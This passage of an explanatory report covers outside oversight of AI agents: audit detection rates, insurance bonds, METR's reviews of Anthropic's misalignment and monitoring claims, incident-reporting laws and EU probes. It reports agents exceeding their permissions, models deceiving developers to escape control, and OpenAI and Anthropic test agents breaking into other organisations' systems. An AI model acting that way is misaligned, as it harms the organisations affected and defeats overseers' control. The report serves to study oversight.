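In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded approvals and other important details as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. A company can improve its audits by saving, as structured data, who approved each payment, for what amount and to which account.

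The system also raised false alarms, at a rate of 7.4% with the better records. If an agent broke a promise in 100 of 10,000 sessions, checking every session at these rates would flag about 80 of those 100, along with about 730 sessions in which it kept its promises. The bond discourages customers from filing unfounded claims, but a provider would still need more precise rules before it risked much money on them.

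The insurance approach works only for rules that software can check against a record of actions. In many such cases the company could block the action beforehand, and rejecting a payment to an unknown account is better than being compensated for it later. Insurance is more useful when the agent runs on a vendor's systems, where the customer can't install its own limits. Even then, the customer has to trust the vendor to connect the recording software properly.

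#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Independent reviewers can look for problems that no fixed rule covers, if the developer lets them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

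If a model is safe mostly because of what it can't do, a more capable version removes part of the reason for trusting it. Any company that uses these models should therefore conduct a review when it gets a new one, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessments, but the public saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

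Outside reviewers who are given access can also disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Other outsiders can weigh that judgement but can't check most of the evidence behind it, and METR can't make Anthropic act on it.

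#### Reporting laws

California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

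These laws will reveal little about ordinary failures. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier doesn't have to report it, and a break-in that injures nobody may not count either. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find an incident from January, and a 72-hour rule would not have made it look sooner.

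A company can fill part of this gap by contract, for example by requiring its vendor to report, within three days, any incident in which the same agent exceeded its permissions at another customer. Otherwise, each customer may have to discover the same fault for itself.

#### The European investigations

The European Commission has the strongest powers of these outside bodies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first occasion to use these powers, which arose after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing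 the companies' answers to its questions as of 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The first disclosures came in July, so this is slower than an undo window or even a quarterly audit. A large fine could still change how developers isolate their tests, which no customer can inspect, but the Commission may not have the authority to impose one. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, and some argue that its research exemption covers the kind of testing in which these agents did their damage.
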